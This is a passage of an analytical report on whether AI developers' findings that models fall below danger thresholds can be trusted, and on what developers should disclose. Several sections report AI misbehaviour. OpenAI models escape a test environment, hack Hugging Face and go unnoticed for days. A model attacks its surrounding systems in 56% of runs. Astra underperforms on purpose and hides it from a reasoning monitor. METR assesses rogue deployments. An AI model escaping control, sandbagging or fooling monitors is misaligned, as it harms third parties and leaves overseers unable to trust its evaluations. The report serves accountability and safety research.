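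Critics said at the time that some of OpenAI's thresholds were too high. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum written when the first version came out in 2023, welcomed the framework as good for AI safety. A day later, its author added that the High and Critical thresholds seemed "way too high", because a system could very plausibly kill everyone without reaching Critical in any category. Stein-Perlman wrote that the High cyber threshold in version 2, released in 2025, depended on models automating attacks, though models might make human hackers far more dangerous before then. People who wanted these thresholds lowered can't consistently object to any change at all.

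A company that wants to raise a threshold often points out that a model has crossed it and nothing terrible has happened. That is some evidence that the threshold was too low, but less than it appears when the harm is rare. If each model that crossed a threshold had a 5% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, about 97% of them would cause none in their first six months.

The critics' better answer is that developers should announce a revision before they have the results it will affect, for the same reason that medical researchers register how they will judge a drug trial before it starts. A company that tests new models every few weeks may always have some results in hand, but it can judge any model already in testing under both the old text and the new, and publish both findings. This would take little extra work because the tests are the same. If Anthropic had done this in 2026, readers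 would know whether each model since Opus 4.6 had crossed the old entry-level threshold.

OpenAI has partly followed this practice with Astra. Before it had a new text, it announced that it would revise the framework, and it rated Astra under the old one. But it is still writing the replacement, already knowing Astra's results, so when the new framework appears, the obvious check is whether Astra would still be rated Critical under it.

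## How null results have held up

To prove a null result wrong, someone would have to show that the model was over the company's threshold, as worded, when the company cleared it. No public case seems to show this. But accidents and outside testers have revealed more ability than a developer expected, and developers have sometimes applied stronger safeguards to a model without being sure it needed them.

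### The Hugging Face break-in

The best-known surprise came in July 2026, when several OpenAI models got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI was running them on a very hard hacking test without the safeguards it uses in its products. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), an unreleased research prototype led the effort and GPT-5.6 Sol took part. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI did not find evidence that its own models were responsible until 20 July. On 17 July, it had contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether its own data was affected.

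OpenAI hadn't been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated the model, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki's account in The Next Web. OpenAI wrote that it had focused its monitoring on staff use of its strongest models and on its main training runs, which it considered the riskiest work.

So the people with the best access to the model misjudged its abilities. That is a reason to doubt null results, which depend on the judgment of people at the same company. But the break-in didn't disprove a published null result, because OpenAI had published no finding about the prototype and already treated Sol as High in cybersecurity.

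OpenAI's finding that Sol was below Critical is the closest thing to a null result in this case. The break-in doesn't settle whether that finding was right. A stronger model led it, and Forlini reports that some of the models had reasoning budgets far beyond what OpenAI sells. METR and Redwood Research, which studied the records at OpenAI's request, found that about 700 agents took part. The Critical threshold also concerns hardened targets, and it isn't clear whether the systems involved would count as hardened. On 7 August, OpenAI repeated that it had assessed Sol as High rather than Critical, but didn't say whether it had reassessed Sol after the break-in.

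Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argues that the models' ability shouldn't have surprised anyone. The UK AI Security Institute had found that Sol could consistently take over a realistic simulation of a company's network, which it estimated would take human experts several working days. Irregular had seen Sol find previously unknown flaws in widely used software. If Epoch AI is right, the published tests gave a fair picture of what such models could do, and OpenAI's mistake was how it ran its own laboratory. It treated Sol as dangerous enough to need strong safeguards when customers used it, yet ran a stronger model on hacking tasks without adequate monitoring.

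Besides underestimating the model, OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which covers OpenAI's technical report on the incident, reports that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, 11 days before the main part of the attack began. It also reports that the models got into systems belonging to users of at least two other services.

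Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in. It also built a new test to see whether a model stuck on a nearly impossible task would attack the systems around it. OpenAI reported that, without production safeguards, Sol tried to in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. Capability evaluations measure what a model can do when someone tells it to, so even a very good one would not have detected this tendency.

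### GPT-5 in other hands

The strongest challenge to a published null result concerned OpenAI's GPT-5. When OpenAI released the model in August 2025, it reported that GPT-5 did not meet the High threshold in cybersecurity. It also reported that GPT-5 was about as good as o3 at capture-the-flag challenges and, like o3, couldn't get through any of its practice networks unaided.

XBOW, which sells automated penetration testing (authorized attempts to break into a customer's systems), got very different results when it put GPT-5 into its own platform with specialized tools, teams of agents and a central coordinator. *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* (De Moor and Ziegler, 2025) reports that the pass rate on XBOW's internal benchmark rose from 55% with a combination of Anthropic and Google models to 79% with GPT-5. The system also hacked nearly twice as many live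 targets in the same time.

XBOW had seen little benefit from o3. So OpenAI's tests had shown o3 and GPT-5 as roughly equal even though GPT-5 was apparently much better at real hacking, at least with the right software around it. OpenAI had also asked Irregular, an outside tester, to test GPT-5, and that didn't prevent the mismatch between test results and real ability.

It is harder to say whether GPT-5 was over the threshold. A model can qualify as High by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice, which sounds a lot like what XBOW's product does. But XBOW was already doing this with older models, so if its results count, GPT-5 wasn't the first model to cross the threshold. A criminal would also have had to build a comparable platform. De Moor and Ziegler wrote that they were not disputing OpenAI's assessment, and they had a commercial reason to emphasize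 how much their platform adds.

OpenAI's rules call for strong scaffolds, and an outside company had quickly found a much better one than OpenAI's. The null result therefore looks less secure than OpenAI made it sound, though nobody has shown that it was false.

METR's higher scores for Sonnet 3.6 and o1 were similar, in that neither put a model over a threshold.

### Ratings made before the evidence was clear

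Developers have also erred, or at least risked erring, in the other direction. The first prominent case was Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic's policy at the time required stronger safeguards if a model had reached a threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* states that the company applied the safeguards to Opus 4 although it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them.

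Anthropic therefore had to give up a null result that it couldn't support, even though it had no proof of danger. Its rule required it to show that the model was safe, as the critics want. The decision was also easier than it might have been. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had decided its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't need the safeguards but had started preparing them for later models. The safeguards were ready by the time Opus 4 was, although eight days before the release Anthropic had narrowed what they had to cover.

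OpenAI took a similar step in biology that summer. It warned in June 2025 that its models were approaching High, and in July it released ChatGPT Agent, which it rated High, according to Axios. Three months earlier, it had described o3 as "on the cusp" and left it below the threshold. OpenAI doesn't appear to have rated o3 again, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change came from a stronger model and how much from a stricter reading of the evidence.

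OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, two months after it publicly said it would plan as though each new model could be High. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking* system card suggests that this first model was GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model. It describes GPT-5.4 Thinking, from the following month, as the first general-purpose model with High safeguards, and says those safeguards built on the ones for GPT-5.3 Codex.

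These ratings count in the developers' favor, but they can't show that the developers' judgment was accurate. If Opus 4 was in fact well below the threshold, Anthropic used some unnecessary safeguards and nobody will ever know. OpenAI's biology rating for Astra has the same problem. Three of the four tests put the model above the threshold, but OpenAI thinks two of those may be saturated.

### Astra's path to Critical

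Astra's cyber rating is more informative because OpenAI published its suspicion before investigating it. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported that this could be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing work on its own model over cyber concerns. OpenAI also voluntarily told the White House that it would delay the release.

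On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached Critical. Part of its evidence came from a new test. OpenAI didn't trust Astra's perfect score on a public exploit-writing test, so it built another from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in a browser component. Astra did much better on this test than Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

OpenAI's experts then had Astra try to attack a widely used browser and a hardened operating system. They supervised for safety but weren't allowed to suggest ideas. Astra built working attacks on both, and the one on the operating system took less than 12 hours.

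An outside test had more mixed results. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real systems, but none in the hardest category. Sol solved 34. According to the OpenAI system card, Irregular observed no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Since the Critical threshold is about hardened targets, a company that wanted to avoid a Critical rating could have used this result to argue that Astra fell short.

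OpenAI relied on its own results, which were more alarming than Irregular's, possibly because OpenAI tried harder. Its experts gave Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents, while Irregular ran its tests without access to the public internet. OpenAI seems to have gotten more out of the model than Irregular did, whereas critics usually complain that developers get less out of their models than outsiders do. The results may also differ because the two defined "hardened" differently.

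OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. It initially limited the strongest cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that the company expected its safeguards to block or slow some legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. OpenAI also runs extra monitoring whenever customers use Astra with tools, at what it calls significant computing cost. A delay of less than a month is not a huge sacrifice, and being the first to reach Critical is a kind of advertisement. Still, a null result would have spared the company the delay, the access limits and the extra monitoring.

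On 14 August, a week after OpenAI's first warning, Anthropic said it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The two companies had different models and rules, so the contrast between their positions doesn't show which was more careful.

### An awkward finding about Astra's null result

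OpenAI also published a result that weakens confidence in its own tests. When it told Astra to deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor reading Astra's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate wrong answers. The same monitor caught nearly all of Sol's. On a set of coding tasks, the monitor caught none of Astra's deliberate failures.

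OpenAI concluded that if Astra secretly tried to underperform, the company "would likely be unable to catch it reliably". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) listed this problem among the most important facts about the launch, a choice that is hard to explain as marketing.

This matters most for self-improvement, where OpenAI still reports that Astra is below High. In one of the tests behind that finding, Astra had to find 41 real bugs that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days to fix. It scored 78%, which OpenAI says is below its indicative threshold. A model that deliberately missed a few bugs could get the same score. There is no evidence that Astra did this, since it hid its ability only when OpenAI told it to. But OpenAI can no longer rule out deliberate underperformance just by having a monitor read the model's reasoning.

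### What outside testers concluded

The broadest outside check so far is METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used them. METR found that agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, when progress was easy to check. The agents were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

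That fits the developers' findings that their models couldn't yet replace their researchers, since research needs a lot of judgment. The support is indirect, because METR was not rating the models against each company's thresholds. It mainly asked whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one, but couldn't hide a large one from an active investigation or keep it running if the company made a serious effort to shut it down.

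The Hugging Face break-in two months later is consistent with this. Hundreds of agents did something their developer hadn't authorized and went unnoticed for about a week, but nobody was investigating them for most of that time. METR had warned that more robust rogue deployments would become much more plausible within months. The warning, from an outside group with good access, was thus more useful than OpenAI's own assumptions.

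Government testers have mostly confirmed developers' alarming findings. When Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Claude Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking, skeptics suspected the claim was marketing. The UK AI Security Institute then tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found it about as strong as Mythos. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* gives GPT-5.5's success rate on expert-level tasks as 71.4%. The institute attributed such skills to general progress in autonomy, reasoning and coding. If so, a developer can't assume a model is harmless in cybersecurity just because nobody trained it to hack.

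The institute also supported OpenAI's unflattering account of Astra. It found that Astra could control what appeared in its written reasoning 93% of the time, compared with 48% for Sol, and could solve much harder mathematics problems than Sol could without writing down any reasoning. Both abilities could help a model evade monitoring, but the institute did not test whether Astra does so.

The AI Security Institute has studied more than 30 leading systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which describes an extraordinary pace of development. Such trends help show whether a company's claims are plausible, but they don't establish whether a particular model exceeded the company's threshold.

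### Why nobody can calculate an error rate

To find out what share of null results are wrong, someone would have to retest a representative sample of cleared models with better methods than the developers used. Few such retests exist, and outsiders tend to choose models that look interesting. Axios reported in July 2026 that fast releases and soaring computing costs were putting pressure on the people who do this work.

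A handful of retests wouldn't be enough to estimate how often null results are wrong. If outsiders picked five null results at random, retested them properly and found one wrong, the 95% confidence interval for the true error rate would run from about 0.5% to 72%.

The absence of catastrophes is also weak evidence that null results are correct, because it would be likely even if several were wrong. Suppose 10 of the null results published so far are wrong, and each of the 10 models they cover has a 2% chance of contributing to a catastrophe within a year. The chance of a year with no catastrophe would be $0.98^{10}$, or about 82%, compared with 100% if none of the null results were wrong.

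Safeguards make the record even harder to interpret. Epoch AI thinks the strongest hacking models have probably done more good than harm so far because OpenAI and Anthropic restrict access to them. On that view, the lack of serious attacks reflects the restrictions more than the models' abilities. Even models with null results have some protections, such as the monitor OpenAI added for o3's answers about biology.

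Models with downloadable weights may eventually provide a better test, because their developers can't restrict access in the same way. Epoch AI cites estimates that one of them, GLM 5.2, had hacking skills between those of Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which came out four to seven months earlier. If open models reach the level of Mythos or Sol and serious attacks don't follow, the skeptics will have a much stronger case. Serious attacks would show that the abilities were dangerous, but not whether developers had cleared earlier models correctly.

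### Caution when the danger was already plain

Critics object, with good reason, to counting precautionary ratings in the developers' favor, because the developers may have become cautious only when a null result would have been hard to defend. Until May 2025, Anthropic had released every model with only its baseline protections, and OpenAI first rated a model High in biology that July. By then, models were beating experts on many of the written tests.

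The developers can answer that thresholds are supposed to work this way, since it would have been pointless to apply the strongest safeguards to weak models. The Opus 4 case also involved doubt, because Ho and Berg did not consider the tests strong evidence of danger.

A better test of the objection is how a developer acts when the evidence is unclear and caution would hurt its business. The precautionary ratings in biology and cybersecurity still let companies release their models with safeguards they had already built or could add within weeks. In AI research, where its old rules could have forced a pause, Anthropic kept its null result for Opus 4.6 although it couldn't cleanly rule the capability out. Anthropic may have been right, as METR's evidence of weak strategic judgment suggests, but it resolved the uncertainty in its own favor in the one area where caution could have hurt it most.

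## What a developer would have to disclose

Most doubts about null results arise because outsiders couldn't see details such as which version of a model the company tested or what score would have changed its mind. Few rest on proof that a finding was wrong. The company already knows nearly all of these details, so it could settle many of the disputes by publishing more of its records.

### Seven disclosures

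To answer the critics' charges, a developer would have to disclose:

1. The elicitation settings for each test, and the best score any outsider has got from the same model or a close relative. The settings include the scaffold, the tools, the number of attempts, the token limit, any extra training, and whether the developer used a helpful-only version.
2. The exact version behind each score, and what the developer changed afterwards.
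3. The dates on which staff started using the model, testing began and ended, the company reached its decision, and customers got access.
4. The score that would have counted as crossing the threshold, with evidence that the company fixed it before seeing the results.
5. Every test the company ran, including the ones it dropped, with a reason for dropping each.
6. The reasoning that leads from the scores to the conclusion, and what later evidence would overturn it.
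7. How many of the people who judged the results disagreed, and why.

Comparing the developer's score with an outsider's is probably the easiest check on weak elicitation. When Anthropic published its low RE-Bench score for Sonnet 3.7, METR had already obtained a score more than twice as high with the previous model. A few sentences explaining the gap would have shown whether the critics were right. If a new model has no outside score yet, the developer can use the previous model's for comparison, and add a note if an outsider later does much better, as XBOW did with GPT-5.

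Somebody at the company can look up the version and the dates in minutes. OpenAI would have avoided most of the o1 dispute if it had said from the start which checkpoint produced each score.

Listing every test matters because accurate scores can mislead readers when others are left out. Suppose a dangerous model has an even chance of scoring below the cutoff on any one test, and the results are independent. If the developer picks three tests in advance, the model will score low on all three only one time in eight. If the developer instead runs six tests and reports only three low scores, the chance of having at least three to report is 42 in 64, or about 66%. Readers would see the same three low scores either way. This can happen without dishonesty, because there is often a respectable reason to drop a test that gave an odd result.

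Disclosing dissent is useful because a committee's judgment, not a score, usually decides the matter. A finding that all 11 members accepted is different from one that passed six to five. Publishing names might make staff less candid, but a vote count and a summary of the objectors' reasons would be enough. A company could still choose a panel it expects to agree, so the report should also state who was eligible to object.

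### STREAM

The closest existing standard is a checklist called STREAM. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed it in August 2025 after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It covers benchmark tests of chemical and biological capability, and its 28 criteria fall into six groups:

| Group | What a model report should give |
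|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The capability and threat the test is about; the results that would rule the capability in or out; an example question with a response |
| Construction and scoring | The number and type of questions; the scoring method; how the testers created the marking criteria and checked their quality; who or what graded the answers, by what process, and how far graders agreed |
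| Elicitation | The exact version tested; the safety measures active during the test; the elicitation techniques in enough detail |
| Model performance | Representative figures such as the average or maximum; the uncertainty and the number of runs; results under other test conditions |
| Baseline | Who the human participants were, how they scored and how the testers got good work from them; otherwise, why a human comparison wasn't suitable and what to compare with instead |
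| Interpretation | The overall conclusion and the evidence for it; what would prove it wrong, and whether the developer registered this in advance; predictions about near-term performance; the time allowed for interpreting results before release; notable disagreements |

STREAM therefore covers much of what the critics want, including the cutoff, the reasoning and the dissent. But the checklist has no item for changes made to the model after testing, for the best outside score or for tests the developer dropped. It also measures only how well a developer reports a test, so a developer could get full marks for perfectly describing a test that was very easy or badly designed.

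In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (October 2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti applied the checklist to three reports from that spring. For most of the tests, two of the researchers scored the report separately, and then all three met to settle disagreements. They sent the results to the companies' safety teams for comment. A report could satisfy a criterion fully, partly or not at all, and the counts below include partial credit.

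| Report | Test | Criteria met |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | Open questions on laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 |
| OpenAI o3 | Long written answers on biological threats | 8 of 22 |
| Anthropic Claude 4 | Its best-reported test | 11 of 23 |
| Google DeepMind Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-reported tests | 5 of 19 |

The totals differ because some criteria don't apply to every test. Reed and colleagues also combined the best reporting from all three companies. The combination at least partly met 16 of 23 criteria and fully met eight, so each company could have improved its report a lot just by copying the others.

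No company met the remaining seven. None gave an example question, a full account of its elicitation, or the concrete conditions under which its conclusion would be wrong. The last omission is the most serious for a null result, because without such conditions no score can count against the finding.

Reed and colleagues also showed how much readers can miss when a developer leaves out one detail. Google published Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six tests without saying how people did on them. Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other sources and found that the model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. One of these comparisons is rough, because the experts took a harder version of the test than the model did.

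Their other example comes from the o3 card, where o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on virology questions with one right answer. SecureBio, which built the test, later asked both models to pick every right answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The easier format had hidden an improvement. SecureBio published its recommended format only after the o3 card came out, so OpenAI couldn't have followed it, but OpenAI could have warned readers that scores on the easier format might level off even as models improved.

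These scores are harsh in some ways, because the reports predate the checklist and all three graders helped write it. But the graders picked three of the most detailed reports available, so other developers' reports were probably worse. Some reporting has improved since then. For example, the GPT-5.4 card gives the experts' score that OpenAI used as a cutoff for its new protocol test.

### Evaluation Cards and proof of timing

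*Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) is a newer proposal that covers AI evaluation in general. It reviews 52 papers on good practice and sorts the recommendations into five stages: designing a test, preparing to run it, running it, maintaining it, and reporting the results. The preparation stage includes the protocol, the scoring method, pilot runs, human baselines, and checks for leaked questions and for models that detect they are being tested. Later stages include logs of the runs and any differences between them. Someone with all of this could usually tell whether a developer had dropped a test or changed versions halfway through.

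Ghosh and colleagues also built a public website that automatically collects evaluation results and flags missing information. They included only items likely to appear in published documents, and left commitments made before a run to preregistration systems, where researchers record their plans in advance. They did this because few people have taken up earlier forms that testers had to fill in by hand. But an automatic collector can't find a cutoff or an abandoned run that the developer never published, so the website can't be used to answer the charges that depend on them.

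The website does show how rarely anyone checks a score. It covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where several organizations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the study's 5% cutoff about half the time. When developers and outsiders had both reported the same result, outsiders had filled in 16.6% of the fields needed to repeat the test and developers had filled in none. Most of these are ordinary benchmarks, and danger tests may differ, but the figures are a good reason to ask for an outside comparison.

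A company can prove when it chose its cutoffs without publishing them early. It writes down the tests, settings and cutoffs, then runs the document through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters, and publishes only the string. Changing one digit in the document would give a different string, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the text. When the company later releases the document, anyone can recompute the string and check whether it matches the published one.

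This method has some loopholes. If the document says only "the cutoff is 60%", an outsider could find the cutoff by trying every percentage until one matched, so the company has to add random text. A company could also publish strings for several documents with different cutoffs and reveal only the convenient one. A public log with one entry per model would prevent that. A string dated 1 March proves that the document existed by then, but only the company knows whether it had already run the tests, and this problem is harder to fix. The date is much more convincing if it falls before the model finished training.

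### What the law requires

Until recently, developers chose what to publish. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, changed this for companies that train models with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Most of its duties fall on those that also have annual revenue above $500 million. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025).

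A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it defines and assesses its thresholds. By the time it deploys a new or substantially modified model, it must publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outsiders took part. If it makes a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. It must also regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of the risk from its internal use of its models.

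SB 53 therefore mostly resolves the complaint about late reports. If it had been in force in 2025, xAI probably could not have legally waited six weeks after releasing Grok 4 to publish its report, assuming the model was large enough for the law to apply. Google might have argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro was exempt as an experiment, because the law doesn't treat a model as released if the developer shares it mainly for development or evaluation. But that would be hard to argue for a model on sale to subscribers.

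The law also partly addresses the charge about moved thresholds. OpenAI would probably have had to publicly justify its narrower commitment to fine-tuning, though it could have argued that the change wasn't material. But a company can still change a threshold after seeing a result, as long as it publishes a reason within 30 days. The law does little about the other charges because it requires only summaries of results. A developer can comply without naming a checkpoint, a token limit or a cutoff score.

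New York's RAISE Act will impose very similar duties from 1 January 2027. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the final amendment on 27 March 2026. The amendment, New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), requires frameworks to describe "in detail" how a company handles its thresholds, while California's wording is looser. It also creates an office that can make rules, including new reporting and publication requirements. New York could apparently use those rules to require most of the seven disclosures without passing another law.

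The European Union requires much more detail, but most of it goes to the regulator. The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and companies can meet them by following a voluntary code of practice or by other suitable means, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the Commission can demand documents, get access to models for its own evaluations and order corrective measures.

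Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a developer gives the AI Office an unredacted report by the time a model goes on the market, apart from anything that national security law requires it to remove. In some cases, the developer can send an interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later. The full report contains:

- all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, with the elicitation methods and comparisons across versions and with people;
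- at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test;
- what access and resources the developer gave its own testers and outside ones;
- a detailed justification for accepting the risk, and the foreseeable conditions under which it would stop being valid.

The justification has to include a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation and for how accurate similar assessments have been. No US law described here requires this. Developers must also update the report when further training, new tools or more computing time materially changes what a model can do. This update requirement seems to cover a product like OpenAI's dots.

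The public gets much less information. Under the code, developers publish a summary only when doing so is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and they may remove commercially sensitive information. The table shows how fully each standard covers the seven disclosures.

| Disclosure | STREAM | California and New York | EU code (to the AI Office) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation settings and best outside score | Settings only | No | Settings, plus available reports from outside testers |
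| Version tested and later changes | Version only | New report for a substantially modified model | Yes |
| Dates | Time allowed for interpreting results | Release date | Report due around release |
| Cutoff fixed beforehand | Yes | Thresholds, but not cutoff scores | Measurable risk levels, but no advance registration |
| Every test run | Number of runs, but not dropped tests | No | All relevant results |
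| Reasoning | Yes | Summary of assessments | Yes, in detail |
| Dissent | Notable disagreements | No | How the company decided, but not who disagreed |

### Publishing and verifying

California lets companies decide how to manage the risks, makes them disclose the evidence, and has government bodies check what they say. In *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Bateman and colleagues defend this approach as a way to gather evidence while nobody knows enough to write detailed rules. They treat several practical questions as open, including how detailed a framework should be, and think California needs more capacity for evaluation and assessment.

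The weak part of the California and New York laws is verification. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California's SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the state attorney general's suspicions. The law's text supports this objection, since it lets the attorney general sue but gives no state body a routine right to examine a model or its test records. New York's bill originally required outside audits, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that neither state's final law requires them.

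Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks much of the talk about verification is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove, and that the field has no settled way to measure the danger. She says the field first needs far more concrete evidence from companies and outside investigators, published in enough detail for readers to reach their own conclusions.

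She expects three benefits from this. Companies would learn from one another, which is difficult in private for legal and competitive reasons. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from going fast, could help set standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators, so it would be harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one. That last benefit matters a lot for null results, because developers usually choose their own outside testers.

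Cotra is writing about loss of control, and her argument applies only partly to tests of dangerous capabilities. Nobody can verify that a model gives novices no "meaningful" help until the developer has said how much help is meaningful, so in that case publication does have to come first. But an outsider could already check which version produced a score, or whether the company ran six tests or nine. Putting off these simple checks until the science is better would be a mistake. Cotra also accepts some limits. METR left its prompts and code out of its report on the Hugging Face break-in, and readers still have to trust that outside investigators aren't lying.

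In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) proposes that the EU make companies disclose their judgment calls as well as their evidence. She argues that the code lets developers decide which choices are worth mentioning, and that they often present these choices as technical ones. Her first example is OpenAI's decision to count Astra's refusals as correct answers. She considers the decision defensible, but it is a judgment about which kind of error is worse, and OpenAI didn't have to label it as one.

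Martino Lena wants the AI Office to keep a public list of the points in a model's life where such choices arise, and developers to state what they chose at each point and why. The regulator wouldn't prescribe an answer, but it could compare companies and question the outliers. For a null result, the list might include how many attempts to allow, when to stop elicitation, and how to count cheating. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol went from about 11 hours to more than 270 depending on how cheating was counted.

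Companies might fill in the list with standard phrases, since nobody would have defined what counts as a good enough reason. Comparing companies would reduce that risk a little. If one developer stops testing after a million tokens and its rivals continue to 50 million, a standard phrase won't explain the difference. The AI Office would also need enough people to read the answers, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a finding that the office's planned staff and budget look inadequate.

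### Would the details help attackers?

Most of the seven disclosures contain nothing an attacker could use. For example, learning that a company tested a certain checkpoint in March, allowed ten attempts and set 60% as the cutoff for concern would not help anyone make a virus. OpenAI evidently considers cutoffs safe to disclose, since it published several for Astra's biology tests.

Some details are dangerous to publish, including the prompts and scaffolds that bring out a harmful ability, the test questions with their correct answers, and a step-by-step record of where the model failed, which an attacker could use to work out what other help to look for. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave such details out of the report, give them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and print that body's statement in the report. Readers would then know that the independent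 body had seen the omitted details.

SB 53 requires a company that redacts something to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and to keep the original for five years. That should help readers tell whether a redaction protects the public or the company's trade secrets.

### Would published cutoffs distort the tests?

A company that counts a test score of 60% as dangerous has a reason to keep its model's score just below that, whether or not it publishes the cutoff. It could train the model to do badly on the particular questions in the test, or stop improving its prompts when the score gets close. Publishing the cutoff at least lets readers notice a suspicious run of scores just below it. Fixing the elicitation settings in advance as well would make it harder to stop improving the prompts early, and an outsider could test the same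 skill with new questions.

Publishing a cutoff could also help a model hide an ability. Future models will probably train on text that includes old system cards, so they could learn what score to stay under. Astra could underperform without detection when OpenAI told it to, although no model is known to have done this with a published cutoff. Companies could use the hash method to keep the cutoff private until testing ends, and they could change the tests often. This would protect each new test but not a test that a company reuses for years.

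### Could a dishonest developer just lie?

A developer willing to lie can fill in every item on the list. McCaslin and colleagues cite two precedents from other industries. Volkswagen manipulated the emissions tests on its diesel cars, and Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for years.

Detailed disclosure still makes lying riskier, because several employees would know whether a claim like "checkpoint 31 solved 19 of 100 problems" is true. A vague claim like "we found no significant risk" is almost impossible to disprove. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. It also protects employees responsible for assessing these risks if they report serious dangers or violations. New York's lawmakers removed similar protections from their bill, according to MultiState.

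The state fines are small. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York can fine one up to $3 million for repeat violations. For a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, $1 million is 0.01%. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the maximum for that company would be about $300 million.

Spot checks would probably deter lying more than fines in the US do. Suppose a developer reports 40 test results and has falsified four. If an outsider reruns ten chosen at random, the chance of picking at least one of the false ones is

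$$1-\frac{\binom{36}{10}}{\binom{40}{10}} \approx 70\%$$

If only one result is false, the chance of catching it falls to 25%. Scores also vary between runs, so a rerun would expose a large lie more reliably than a small one. The outsider has to choose which tests to rerun after the developer has reported its results, or the developer will know which results to report honestly.

### Who needs to see what

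The security and commercial objections justify limits on who sees certain details, but not on whether anyone outside the company sees them.

| Who should have it | Information |
|---|---|
| Everyone | Versions, dates, number of attempts, token limits, a list of all tests with scores and cutoffs, the reasoning, the number of dissenters and a summary of their reasons |
| A regulator or vetted reviewer | Hazardous questions and answers, the prompts and scaffolds that work best, full records of the runs, details of training, and dissent that refers to any of these |
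| An outsider who reruns the tests | Whether the scores are accurate, and whether someone else can get much higher ones |

The EU code has the best existing provision for reruns after release. Unless a model is no riskier than one already judged safe, the developer must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable released version, the matching version with the fewest safeguards and, where available, the models' reasoning. The developer can't normally delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. But developers choose the evaluators under criteria they write themselves.

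An outsider who reruns the developer's tests wouldn't catch a model that deliberately does badly on them, because the outsider would get the same low scores. An outsider also can't easily tell whether the version on sale is the one the developer tested, though a reviewer inside the company could compare hashes of the two sets of weights.

### Two specimen findings

Both of these specimens are invented, and they describe the same imaginary model, M-4. The first would leave readers to take the company's word for nearly everything:

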